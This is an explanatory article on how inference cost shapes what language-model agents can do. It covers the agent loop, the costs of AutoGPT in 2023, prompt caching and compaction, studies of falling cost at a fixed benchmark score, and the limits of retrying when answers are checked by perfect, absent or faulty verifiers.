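# How inference cost affects the range of tasks language-model agents can perform

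## What is a language-model loop, and what does running one cost?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates a continuation. An agent is a larger program that calls such a model in a loop. After each call, it carries out the action specified in the output, such as running a command or searching the web, and adds the result to the text for the next call. The loop continues until the model outputs a final answer or someone stops the run.

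Inference cost is the cost of running a trained model, as opposed to training it. An agent calls its model many times, sometimes hundreds, and each call costs money. The total limits how long the agent can keep working on a task and how often its owner can afford to start again after a failure. Providers have cut prices steeply since the first popular agents appeared in 2023. People who build and study agents disagree about whether cheaper calls make agents capable of work in general or mainly extend what they can do in areas where answers are easy to check.

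### Tokens, prices and the loop

Providers bill by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI divides the tokens in each call into input (the text sent to the model), cached input (text its servers have recently processed) and output (the text the model returns), and charges a different rate for each. Output costs the most because a model generates it one token at a time but can process a long input in parallel. In spring 2023, OpenAI charged twice as much for output as for input on GPT-4, then its best model. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both charge five times as much for output as for input on their main models.

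Input still makes up a large part of an agent's bill, for reasons that lie in the loop itself. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the one inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the working directory and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a piece of structured text that names an action.
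3. If the output is a tool call, the program executes it and appends the call and its result to the prompt.
4. The program sends the longer prompt to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call.

In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model returns a command that prints the file. Codex runs the command, and the next prompt contains everything in the previous one plus the command and the text of the file. The model keeps nothing between calls, so Codex has to resend the history each time. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. A trajectory is one complete run on one task, and its budget is the most its owner will spend on it.

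### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

The loop became widely known a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, published AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, and Yohei Nakajima's BabyAGI followed on 2 April, according to Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*. VentureBeat's *As AI agents like Auto-GPT speed up generative AI race* listed creating and running a small content marketing business among the uses for BabyAGI.

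BabyAGI worked through a to-do list. GPT-4 carried out a task, the program stored the result in a database, and GPT-4 then wrote new tasks based on that result (Aspiring for Intelligence, *Dawn of the Agents*). AutoGPT had GPT-4 fill in the same form at every step, with entries for thoughts, reasoning, plan, criticism and next action. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) reproduces a step from an instance meant to build websites with the VueJS framework. The next action was a Google search for the latest version of VueJS, and the program waited for the user to type "y" before running it.

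Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* reported that AutoGPT had more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by 21 April, but described the usefulness of such agents for real tasks as unclear. Some users soon found that AutoGPT was still repeating itself after running all night. An early reviewer of BabyAGI complained that it kept changing the first task on its list and never moved on to the second.

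AutoGPT's trouble came partly from lost context. A model's context window is the most text it can handle in one call, and the version of GPT-4 that Xiao priced had a window of 8,000 tokens, which a few long steps could fill. AutoGPT stored older results in a database and retrieved whatever looked relevant. Developers suspected that it repeated subtasks because the prompt held no record that it had already done them. Xiao also blamed AutoGPT's small set of functions (web search, files, memory, running code, making images) and GPT-4's poor ability to break a job down into them.

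Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) offers another explanation, drawn from research on imitation. Around 2009 Stephane Ross, then a graduate student, trained a neural network to copy his play in a kart-racing game. The network drove well until it drifted towards the edge of the track. Ross had rarely been there, so the training data had few examples of how to recover, and each error made the next more likely. GPT-4 had also learned mostly by imitation, and a long loop gave it many chances to make a small mistake and then build on it. This explanation is an analogy that nobody tested on AutoGPT, but it fits what users saw. Most of them had given up on both programs by the end of 2023.

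### The price of a 50-step run

The other complaint was about cost. Xiao assumed that every step filled the 8,000-token context window, with 80% input and 20% output. At OpenAI's rates at the time, 6,400 input tokens at $0.03 per thousand cost $0.192, and 1,600 output tokens at $0.06 per thousand cost $0.096, for a total of $0.288 per step. Xiao estimated that a small task took about 50 steps, which would cost $14.40.

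The small task in the example is finding a Christmas recipe. Finding a Thanksgiving recipe afterwards would cost another $14.40, because AutoGPT could not save a sequence of steps that had worked and rerun it with one word changed. Spending the $14.40 also did not guarantee a recipe. A run that kept repeating steps without making progress cost as much per step as one that succeeded.

At the list prices of early December 2026 the same number of tokens costs much less:

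| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One step | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | $30 | $60 | $0.288 | $14.40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.115 | $5.76 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.0014 | $0.07 |

Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and Haiku 5.5 is a small model for simple work in bulk. The prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Prompt caching*. The calculated costs would be the same at OpenAI's prices, because GPT-6.2 Astra is priced the same as Fable 5.2 (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*) and the small GPT-6 Luna is priced the same as Haiku 5.5 (*Flagship models*).

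So the run is 200 times cheaper on a small model but only 2.5 times cheaper on a leading one. Output prices explain much of the second figure, because output accounts for $3.20 of the $5.76 and its price at the top of the market has fallen only from $60 to $40 per million tokens. The comparison is rough, since different models cut text into tokens differently. Anthropic says the token counts from its newer and older tokenizers differ by up to 35% for the same text, and a 35% increase would raise the cost from $5.76 to $7.78. There is also no reason to think that a 2026 model would need the same 50 steps.

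### Why long loops cost more than their step count suggests

Every step in Xiao's example costs the same because the window is small and always full. Current models accept far longer prompts, so an agent can keep its whole history, but that history then adds to the cost of every call.

Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the input. The model processes 1,000 tokens at step 1, 2,000 at step 2 and 50,000 at step 50. The total over *n* steps is 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2. That is about 1.3 million tokens for 50 steps and about 125 million for 500, so ten times as many steps require nearly a hundred times as much input. At Fable 5.2's full input price, the average step costs 20 cents in the 50-step run and $2 in the 500-step run.

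Prompt caching removes most of this repeated work. After processing a prompt, the provider's servers keep the intermediate results for a while. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same tokens, the servers process only the tokens that follow. This works well for agent loops because each prompt is the previous one with something added. Bolin writes that with cache hits, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly with the length of the conversation rather than quadratically.

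The bill does not quite follow, because providers still charge for cached tokens, though at a much lower rate. Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to write new text into Fable 5.2's cache and $0.20 per million to read it back. If each step in the example writes its 1,000 new tokens and reads back all the earlier ones, the input costs are these:

| Input on Claude Fable 5.2 | 50 steps | 500 steps |
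|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 1.3 million | 125 million |
| Cost without caching | $10.20 | $1,002 |
| Cost with caching | $0.75 | $29.95 |

Caching cuts the cost of the long run by 97%. However, ten times the steps still cost 40 times as much, and five sixths of the $29.95 is spent on rereading. The price of a cached read can therefore matter more than the base price for long-running agents. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it kept the base prices at $10 and $50 and cut the price of cached reads by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In this example, that cut alone would have reduced the cost of the 500-step run from about $131 to $37.

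Caches are easy to lose. If any part of the prompt changes, the servers must reprocess everything after the change. Codex once caused cache misses by listing some of its tools in an inconsistent order. Caches also expire. Anthropic's lasts five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used it, so an agent that waits ten minutes for software tests to finish will lose its cache. If the agent's history is 400,000 tokens long, its next call on Fable 5.2 then costs $4 in cache writes, whereas reading the same text from the cache would have cost 8 cents. Customers can pay a higher write price for a cache that lasts one hour.

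The alternative is to shorten the history. Compaction replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary, and Codex does it automatically once the prompt passes a set length. If the 500-step agent replaced its history with a 5,000-token summary after every 50 steps, it would process about 15.5 million tokens instead of 125 million, including the calls that write the summaries. The total would also grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* also recommends a small context because response quality declines as a conversation grows. But a summary leaves things out, and an agent that needs a missing detail 100 steps later is in a position similar to AutoGPT's.

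Compaction can also conflict with caching. Vaughan (2026), who writes a blog about Codex, points out that pruning old messages, which most advice on saving money with agents recommends, changes the start of the prompt and so invalidates the cache. For example, deleting the older half of a 100,000-token history on Fable 5.2 means writing the remaining 50,000 tokens to the cache again, which costs 50 cents, when reading the full history would have cost 2 cents. Each later step then saves 1 cent, so the deletion takes nearly 50 steps to pay for itself. A short summary costs less to write to the cache, which is a reason to compact rarely and drastically instead of trimming constantly.

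### What cheaper loops might change

The value of a cheaper loop depends on what the agent can finish with it, which can be measured by time horizon or by breadth. The two are easy to confuse. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a person would take. An agent with a two-hour time horizon finishes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the agent itself runs. Breadth is the range of kinds of task that an agent completes at an acceptable cost and reliability. An agent could have a time horizon of days in programming but only minutes in bookkeeping, and a longer horizon in programming would add nothing to its breadth.

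One view is that language-model loops can do a wider range of tasks as they get cheaper. In an April 2023 post reproduced by Everyday AI (2023), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared a GPT call to a single computer instruction. One instruction does very little, but many can be combined into a program. Karpathy was not writing about price, but if his comparison holds, cheaper calls allow longer programs, with room to plan, check and try again.

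Others expect cheap loops to spread only where answers can be checked. Retrying is worth the money if a verifier (a software test, a proof checker, a person) can separate good attempts from bad ones. Without a verifier, more attempts produce more candidates but no way to choose among them. In April 2025 the writer Andriy Burkov described a related limit on training, in a passage that Simon Willison quoted on his blog. He argued that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, works only in domains where there is a way to reward the result. His examples were mathematics, logic and code, with factual question answering as a recent addition, so by his account the range of suitable domains was already growing.

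Model quality may matter more than the price of a call. Eric Simons, whose company StackBlitz makes the app-building tool Bolt.new, told an interviewer that the company had tried to build such a product in early 2024 and failed because the models' code was not accurate enough. The same idea worked after new models came out in the middle of that year. Understanding AI links the change to reinforcement learning, which gave models practice at recovering from their own mistakes. On this view, cutting the price of a GPT-4 run from $14.40 to 7 cents would not have made it get stuck less often.

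The dispute is hard to settle with market data because price and quality tend to change together. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had cut its prices by 20% for input and output and by 60% for cached input. Those cuts alone would have reduced even a bill for nothing but cached input to only 40% of its old level, so the newer model must also have used fewer tokens. To separate the effects of price and quality, an experimenter has to vary either the budget or the model while holding the other fixed.

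## How fast is a given level of ability getting cheaper, and why do bills still rise?

One way to separate price from quality is to choose a score on a benchmark (a standard test for models) and track the lowest cost of reaching it. According to most estimates since late 2025, that cost falls by a factor of 5 to 13 each year. The price of a token has fallen more slowly, and the cost of the best available performance has stayed level or risen. People use "the cost of AI" to mean any of these three, so they can disagree about whether agents are getting cheaper even when they are looking at the same market.

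### Tokens, scores and the best available performance

Token prices are the easiest measure of cost to look up. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that they fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices fell more slowly within each market tier. They halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models, which are 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold declines per year. Even the faster rate gives only about a 44-fold decline over six years, so much of the total probably reflects the arrival of cheaper kinds of model.

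The cost of reaching a given score can fall even while the price per token rises. Jean-Stanislas Denain gives an example in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), using FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high reasoning effort to solve roughly 27% of the problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million for the same score. The token count fell nearly ninefold but the cost fell only about threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token must have cost almost three times as much as an o4-mini token.

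The best available performance keeps rising, and the last few points of it are expensive. *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, records the cheapest way to reach each score on a set of 150 answers. A score of about 88% costs under $3, about 95% costs $8, and the top score, another 3.5 points up, costs a further $20. Models can answer nearly two thirds of the questions reliably for about a cent each, so a buyer who wants the top score spends most of the money on a few hard ones.

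### Four attempts to measure the fall

*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, March 2025) tracks the price of reaching various scores on six benchmarks. For each score, it fits an exponential trend to the prices of models that at least matched the score at a lower price than any earlier model. For example, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, at a blended price of $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% at 12 cents per million. On the fitted trend, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell by a factor of 40 per year. That score was a low bar, though, since guessing among four options would get 25%.

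*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost of a correct answer rather than the cost of a token. It divides the cost of an attempt by the chance of success, using whichever model gives the lowest result. If a human expert would be cheaper, or no model can solve the problem, it uses the expert's fee.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole tests. They multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by archived token prices, and then fitted this equation:

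log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score *Y* is ln(*Y*/(1 − *Y*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. The main results leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

The most recent estimate comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), which looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise the findings in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

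| Study | Period | What it priced | Fall per year at a fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Late 2021 to early 2025 | Tokens | 9 to 900 times, median 50 |
| Erol and colleagues | May 2024 to February 2025 | A correct answer, with an expert as the fallback | 24.5 times (MATH 500), 3.23 times (AIME 2024) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to late 2025 | A whole test | 5.3 times (GPQA Diamond), 11.7 (AIME), 4.7 (SWE-bench Verified) |
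| Emberson and Roodman | 2023 to 2026 | A test question | 13 times overall, 7 to 10 (games), 16 to 19 (mathematics) |

MATH 500 and AIME both contain competition math problems, and AIME's are harder. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software.

### Why the estimates disagree

The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. Emberson and Roodman found that it falls by 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, but by 32% a quarter two years later, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Their main example is a level that was reached recently. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. That is a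 725-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold if the cost had fallen 13-fold a year.

The other studies fit this pattern. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond scores and found that costs fell by a factor of 31 a year in the top group but only 1.7 in the bottom one. When Cottier and colleagues dropped all data from before 2024, their median rate of decline rose from a factor of 50 a year to 200. They read this as a recent acceleration, but dropping the older data also gave more weight to young milestones.

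The very high rates also rest on little data. Cottier and colleagues had only 36 price observations. Their trend for matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond uses four prices, which fell from $6.00 to $0.18 in less than eight months. Extrapolating that drop to a full year gives a decline by a factor in the hundreds, but nobody observed prices falling that fast for a year. Gundlach and colleagues had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

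The cost of a task also depends on the number of tokens used. A reasoning model writes out long working, usually hidden from the user, before it answers. Cottier and colleagues excluded such models because a price per token would have made them look too cheap. They checked six of their trends against the cost of running the test and found mostly similar results. The largest gap was a 200-fold yearly fall by test cost against 400-fold by token price. Because the sample excluded reasoning models, the check provided little evidence about them. Denain later called the 2025 figures less than ideal evidence for this reason, and estimated that a given level of ability usually gets very roughly 5 to 10 times cheaper each year.

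Erol and colleagues' two rates differ partly because of the human fallback. Suppose models solve nine problems out of ten for a cent each and an expert charges $10 for the tenth. The average cost is $1.01 per problem. If the models become ten times cheaper, the average falls by less than a cent, because the expert's fee is nearly all of it. More of the work on AIME fell to experts. With the best single model for each test, the average cost was still $2.03 per problem on AIME 2024 but only $0.21 on MATH 500. A slow fall in cost on AIME therefore reflects the problems that models could not yet solve reliably, as well as the price of solving the others.

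### Where the savings come from

Better chips account for a modest part of the fall in price. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, adjusted for inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar has therefore grown about 37-fold, or by a factor of around 1.5 each year.

To estimate how much of the decline comes from software and model design, Gundlach and colleagues studied open-weight models. Anyone may download and host these models, so competition should keep their prices near the cost of running them. Costs for these models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on AIME. Removing a 30% annual decline in hardware costs leaves factors of 3.2 and 3.3, which the paper attributes to better algorithms. But these factors also include any other change unrelated to hardware, such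 as a change in the hosts' margins.

Denain describes several reasons a given level of ability is getting cheaper. Improved training lets small models match older large ones. One method is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one's reasoning. Serving methods have improved too. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. With sparse attention, the model compares each new token with only part of the preceding text. Other methods compress the stored results that prompt caching relies on, or move them to cheaper memory. Developers have also trained models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

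Some of the fall in prices may have commercial causes. On AIME, costs fell by a factor of 11.7 a year across all models but only 4.7 among open-weight ones, which would make sense if the companies with closed models were cutting their margins. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap, and Cottier and colleagues found no clear evidence that shrinking margins had driven prices down. In a comment under Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that investors are subsidising AI companies' customers by covering the companies' losses. If so, part of the decline could reverse when the subsidy ends.

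Cheaper calls and better models are hard to treat as rival explanations of what agents can do, because better models are part of the reason calls got cheaper. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, hardware alone would have cut the cost of a fixed score by only about 1.4 times a year. Much of the rest of the fall came from models that do more with less computation. Erol and colleagues reached a similar view by recalculating the lowest costs with whole classes of model removed, and found that new models had produced most of the savings. They also tested ways of getting more out of an existing model, and found that taking a majority vote over several answers rarely justified its cost.

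### How far the trend applies to agents

All these studies measure ability by benchmark scores, which developers can raise without making a model more useful. Cottier and colleagues warn that developers may train on test questions by accident or use knowledge of a test to guide training, which seems to have become more common since 2024. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* argues that such tuning cannot explain the whole fall in prices. But it could still inflate the scores of the small, cheap models that set the lowest prices. According to Denain, heavily distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle on other tasks.

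Anyone running an agent gets most of these savings by switching models. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a company changing the price of an existing closed model. To get last year's ability at a tenth of the price, an agent's owner usually has to switch to a smaller model with the same score. The two models may perform equally well on a single exam question but differ over hundreds of steps, where small mistakes build up.

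Denain also suspects that a model below some minimum size cannot have strong general abilities as an agent, however well its developers distil it. Nobody has established what that size is. Once models had shrunk to it, further savings would have to come from chips, serving methods and shorter outputs.

Direct evidence on agents is thin. In Gundlach and colleagues' study, the test closest to an agent's work is SWE-bench Verified, and the estimate for it is based on 13 data points. The 90% interval for the yearly fall in cost runs from a factor of 0.68, which would mean rising costs, to a factor of 32. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by Benjamin Dichter, reports a faster fall on an index that includes agentic work and coding in a terminal. Using costs per task measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Dichter found that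 a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year before. The index also includes science questions and other tasks, so the figure is not a rate for agents alone.

### Why the bill goes up

A bill rises when token use grows faster than prices fall. Suppose a task takes 10,000 tokens at $30 per million, and so costs 30 cents. The price then drops to $3 per million, but the user replaces the single call with an agent that uses 300,000 tokens. The task now costs 90 cents, three times as much, because token use rose 30-fold while the price fell tenfold. Whether the user is worse off depends on whether the single call could do the task.

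Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant and that of GPQA Diamond rose, even as the cost of any given score fell sharply. Testers kept moving to larger models with longer reasoning, and some models cost thousands of dollars to run through SWE-bench Verified. In *Razavi-Bench*, the median cost of a fully correct answer fell only from 5.2 cents before 2026 to 3.9 cents since July 2026, because cheaper models had become able to answer. On the same question, the cost of a correct answer rose because answer length grew faster than token prices fell.

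Much of the added length is reasoning. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that hidden reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of test runs with reasoning switched on. Raising the effort setting increased that share but improved accuracy only slightly. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) tested one model on the same 30 competition problems, five times at high effort and five times with no effort setting specified. High effort added about a cent per call on average. It also appeared to raise the cost per correct answer, though the study gives no margin of error for this.

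Agents multiply this by the number of calls. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk on Artificial Analysis's data, gives a range of 20 to 100 turns per agent task. Token use also varies a good deal between models, often enough to cancel a difference in price. The Brooks Review's *LLM vIPD* (2026) estimated the output of several models on Artificial Analysis's index:

| Model | Output tokens per task | Price per million | Output cost per task |
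|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78,000 | $0.28 | $0.02 |
| Kimi K3 | 48,000 | $15 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26,000 | $30 | $0.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 32,000 | $50 | $1.61 |

Kimi K3's tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it used nearly twice as many, so a task cost almost the same with either model. The site inferred most of the token counts from published totals, and the costs leave out input. With all costs included, Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5 at $3.14 per task, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026). Its successor, Fable 5.1, cost $3.69 per task despite having the same base prices and cheaper caching, because its reasoning and answers cost more.

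A lower-priced model can cost more to use. Hindustan Times' *Spending on AI Is Becoming Almost Impossible for Businesses to Budget* describes research by Lingjiao Chen and others, who ran models through more than 6,800 tasks. In 32% of cases, the lower-priced model cost more. On one prompt, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 85 steps for $1, while the lower-priced Gemini 3 Flash failed after nearly 1,000 steps that cost $14. That result may have been an outlier, but it resembles the failed AutoGPT runs of 2023.

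Most of the cost of long coding sessions comes from rereading earlier context, as expected from the arithmetic of the loop. PointFive (2026), a company that sells tools for controlling AI costs, examined 2,908 paid sessions and found that cached context made up about 80% of the bill, while text the model was processing for the first time made up 1.3%. Cutting tool output by 38.4% raised the bill by 6.8%, partly because agents took extra steps to find what had been removed. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of agent tokens on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, came from cached prompts. Token counts therefore exaggerate the growth of agents' bills, since cached tokens are much cheaper than new ones.

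### Capacity for running agents

The stored history has to sit in a chip's memory, so a chip's raw speed is a poor guide to how many agents it can serve. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an Epoch AI analysis from November 2026, Li estimates that all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 had 4.6 times the capacity for this kind of work of those sold by a year earlier, and 2.6 times the peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

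iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the analysis, explains the difference. Epoch AI modelled requests with 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones, a workload that depends heavily on the size and speed of memory. On that measure Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, a much wider gap than their peak speeds would suggest. The index describes what the hardware could do with good software. In a check with the Kimi K3 model, the GB300 delivered only about half of the predicted throughput.

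Demand seems to be growing faster still. Sevilla reached that conclusion in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), and Tom's Hardware reported in September that token use had risen more than 25-fold in a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. If demand stays ahead of supply, providers will have less reason to pass on their hardware savings. Those savings may also shrink. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next step, from the GB300 to the Vera Rubin VR200, to raise capacity per chip about 2.2-fold instead of eightfold.

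## When can more calls turn an unreliable model into a finished task?

Cheaper calls let an agent's owner buy more attempts at a task, or one longer attempt, for the same money. Simple probability shows how much extra attempts help when the verifier is good, poor or absent, and how that benefit shrinks as tasks get longer. Several experiments have tested these predictions.

### Retrying with a perfect verifier

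Suppose an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the attempts are independent, and a free verifier accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds one time in five would finish the task 67% of the time within five attempts, 89% within ten and 99% within twenty. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of tasks solved by at least one of *k* attempts.

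If each attempt costs *c* and passes with probability *p*, an owner who keeps trying until an answer passes needs 1/*p* attempts on average and expects to spend *c*/*p*. This cost per success, which Erol and colleagues tracked as models got cheaper, combines price and quality in one number. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs $1.25 per success, while one that costs $0.01 per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time costs $1 per success. If *p* is zero, the cost per success is infinite, however little each attempt costs.

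*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how much retrying helps on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 reported problems from open-source Python projects. A problem counted as solved if an attempt passed the project's unit tests. The agent ran on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap open-weight model, and made 250 separate attempts at each problem. It solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt.

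The paper's prices per attempt give these costs for all 300 problems:

| Model | Attempts per problem | Solved | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 1 | 15.9% | $2.16 | $0.05 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 250 | 56% | $540 | $3.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 | $0.64 |

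Five attempts with the cheap model solved more problems than one attempt with either expensive model, at about a fifth of the cost per solved problem. Going from five attempts to 250 solved 79 more problems but cost another $529, or about $6.70 for each additional problem solved. Stopping at the first success would have cost somewhat less.

These gains are much smaller than the formula gives when *p* is the average success rate. If every problem had a 15.9% chance of success, five attempts would have solved 58% of them and 27 attempts would have solved 99%. The gains are smaller because problems differ in difficulty. For example, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on half its tasks and 1% of the time on the rest needs an average of about 51 attempts to solve a task, since the easy tasks take 1.1 attempts and the hard ones take 100. Its average success rate of 45.5% would suggest only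 about 2.2 attempts.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalyzes the same attempts and finds that the unsolved share falls roughly in proportion to k^(−0.12), where k is the number of attempts. At that rate, a tenfold price cut spent entirely on retries would solve only about a quarter of the remaining problems. Halving the unsolved share would take more than 300 times as many attempts.

Retrying helps only if the model sometimes succeeds. Brown and colleagues tested this on a set of programming contest problems. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, an older family with little training on code, solved none even with 10,000 attempts.

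### When nothing checks the answers

Many tasks have no test suite. A common substitute is to sample several answers and take the most frequent one. With enough samples, that is almost always the answer the model is most likely to give, so voting helps only if that answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time. A large vote will nearly always be right if no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, but nearly always wrong if one comes up 45% of the time. In the second case, a single sample would be more reliable than the vote.

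Brown and colleagues found that a small Llama model often produced right answers that selection methods failed to pick out. On competition problems from the MATH dataset, at least one sample was right for 82.9% of problems with 100 samples and for 98.44% with 10,000. They tried three ways of choosing a final answer: voting, a separate scoring model, and a combination of the two. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41% accuracy. So for more than half of the problems, the right answer was among the 10,000 samples but the method missed it. A better selection method might have found more of these answers. When the researchers read 105 correct answers to an easier set of word problems, over 90% had sound reasoning.

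Erol and colleagues tried voting among three and among four answers, and neither lowered the cost per success on any of six tests. Neither could have, because a vote among *k* answers costs *k* times as much as one answer. The vote can be right only if at least one of the answers is right, and the chance of that is at most *kp*. The cost per success therefore cannot fall below *c*/*p*, which is the cost per success without voting. But *c*/*p* assumes that the owner can recognise a right answer for free, and an owner who can do that doesn't need a vote. Voting might still be worth paying for where there is no verifier, but we can't determine that from this measure.

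Self-refinement, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, did a little better. It cut the cost per success by 24.9% on GPQA Diamond, the science test, and by 6.7% on BBQ, a test of social bias, but saved nothing on the four tests of arithmetic and mathematics. The largest savings came from spending less on each attempt, by having models estimate how many tokens a question needed and then answer within that budget. This cut the cost per success by 50% on GPQA Diamond and by 66.6% on grade-school word problems.

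### When the verifier makes mistakes

A proof checker never accepts a false proof, but software tests can pass a program that fails in some case nobody thought to test. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that such mistakes put a ceiling on accuracy that no budget can raise. Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and also a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right with probability

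p / (p + f(1 − p))

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they don't change the chance that a passing answer is right.

The paper's appendix gives values for Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The model succeeds 87% of the time on the easy exercises, which make up 58% of the set, and 13% of the time on the hard ones. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. If the owner takes the first program that passes, these values give the following results:

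| Attempts allowed | Right program | Wrong program accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 12% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 28% | 0% |

The third attempt adds more wrong programs than right ones. Easy exercises usually pass on the first attempt, so a rejection raises the chance that the exercise is hard from 42% to 83%. On hard exercises, 63% of the programs that pass are wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the owner should stop after two attempts, even if calls are free. If it does twice as much harm, the owner should stop after one.

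Stroebl and colleagues also measured this directly, using HumanEval's standard tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to decide which programs were really correct. For four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, the best number of attempts was five or fewer when the penalty for a faulty program was four times the benefit of a correct one. For some models, it was much higher when the penalty was small.

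Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. For example, one model's program for returning the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers. The standard tests missed this error because their lists contained only whole numbers. Even with unlimited attempts, several models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, because their programs that passed the standard tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempt. This supports the view that better models matter more than cheaper calls, at least where the tests cover few cases.

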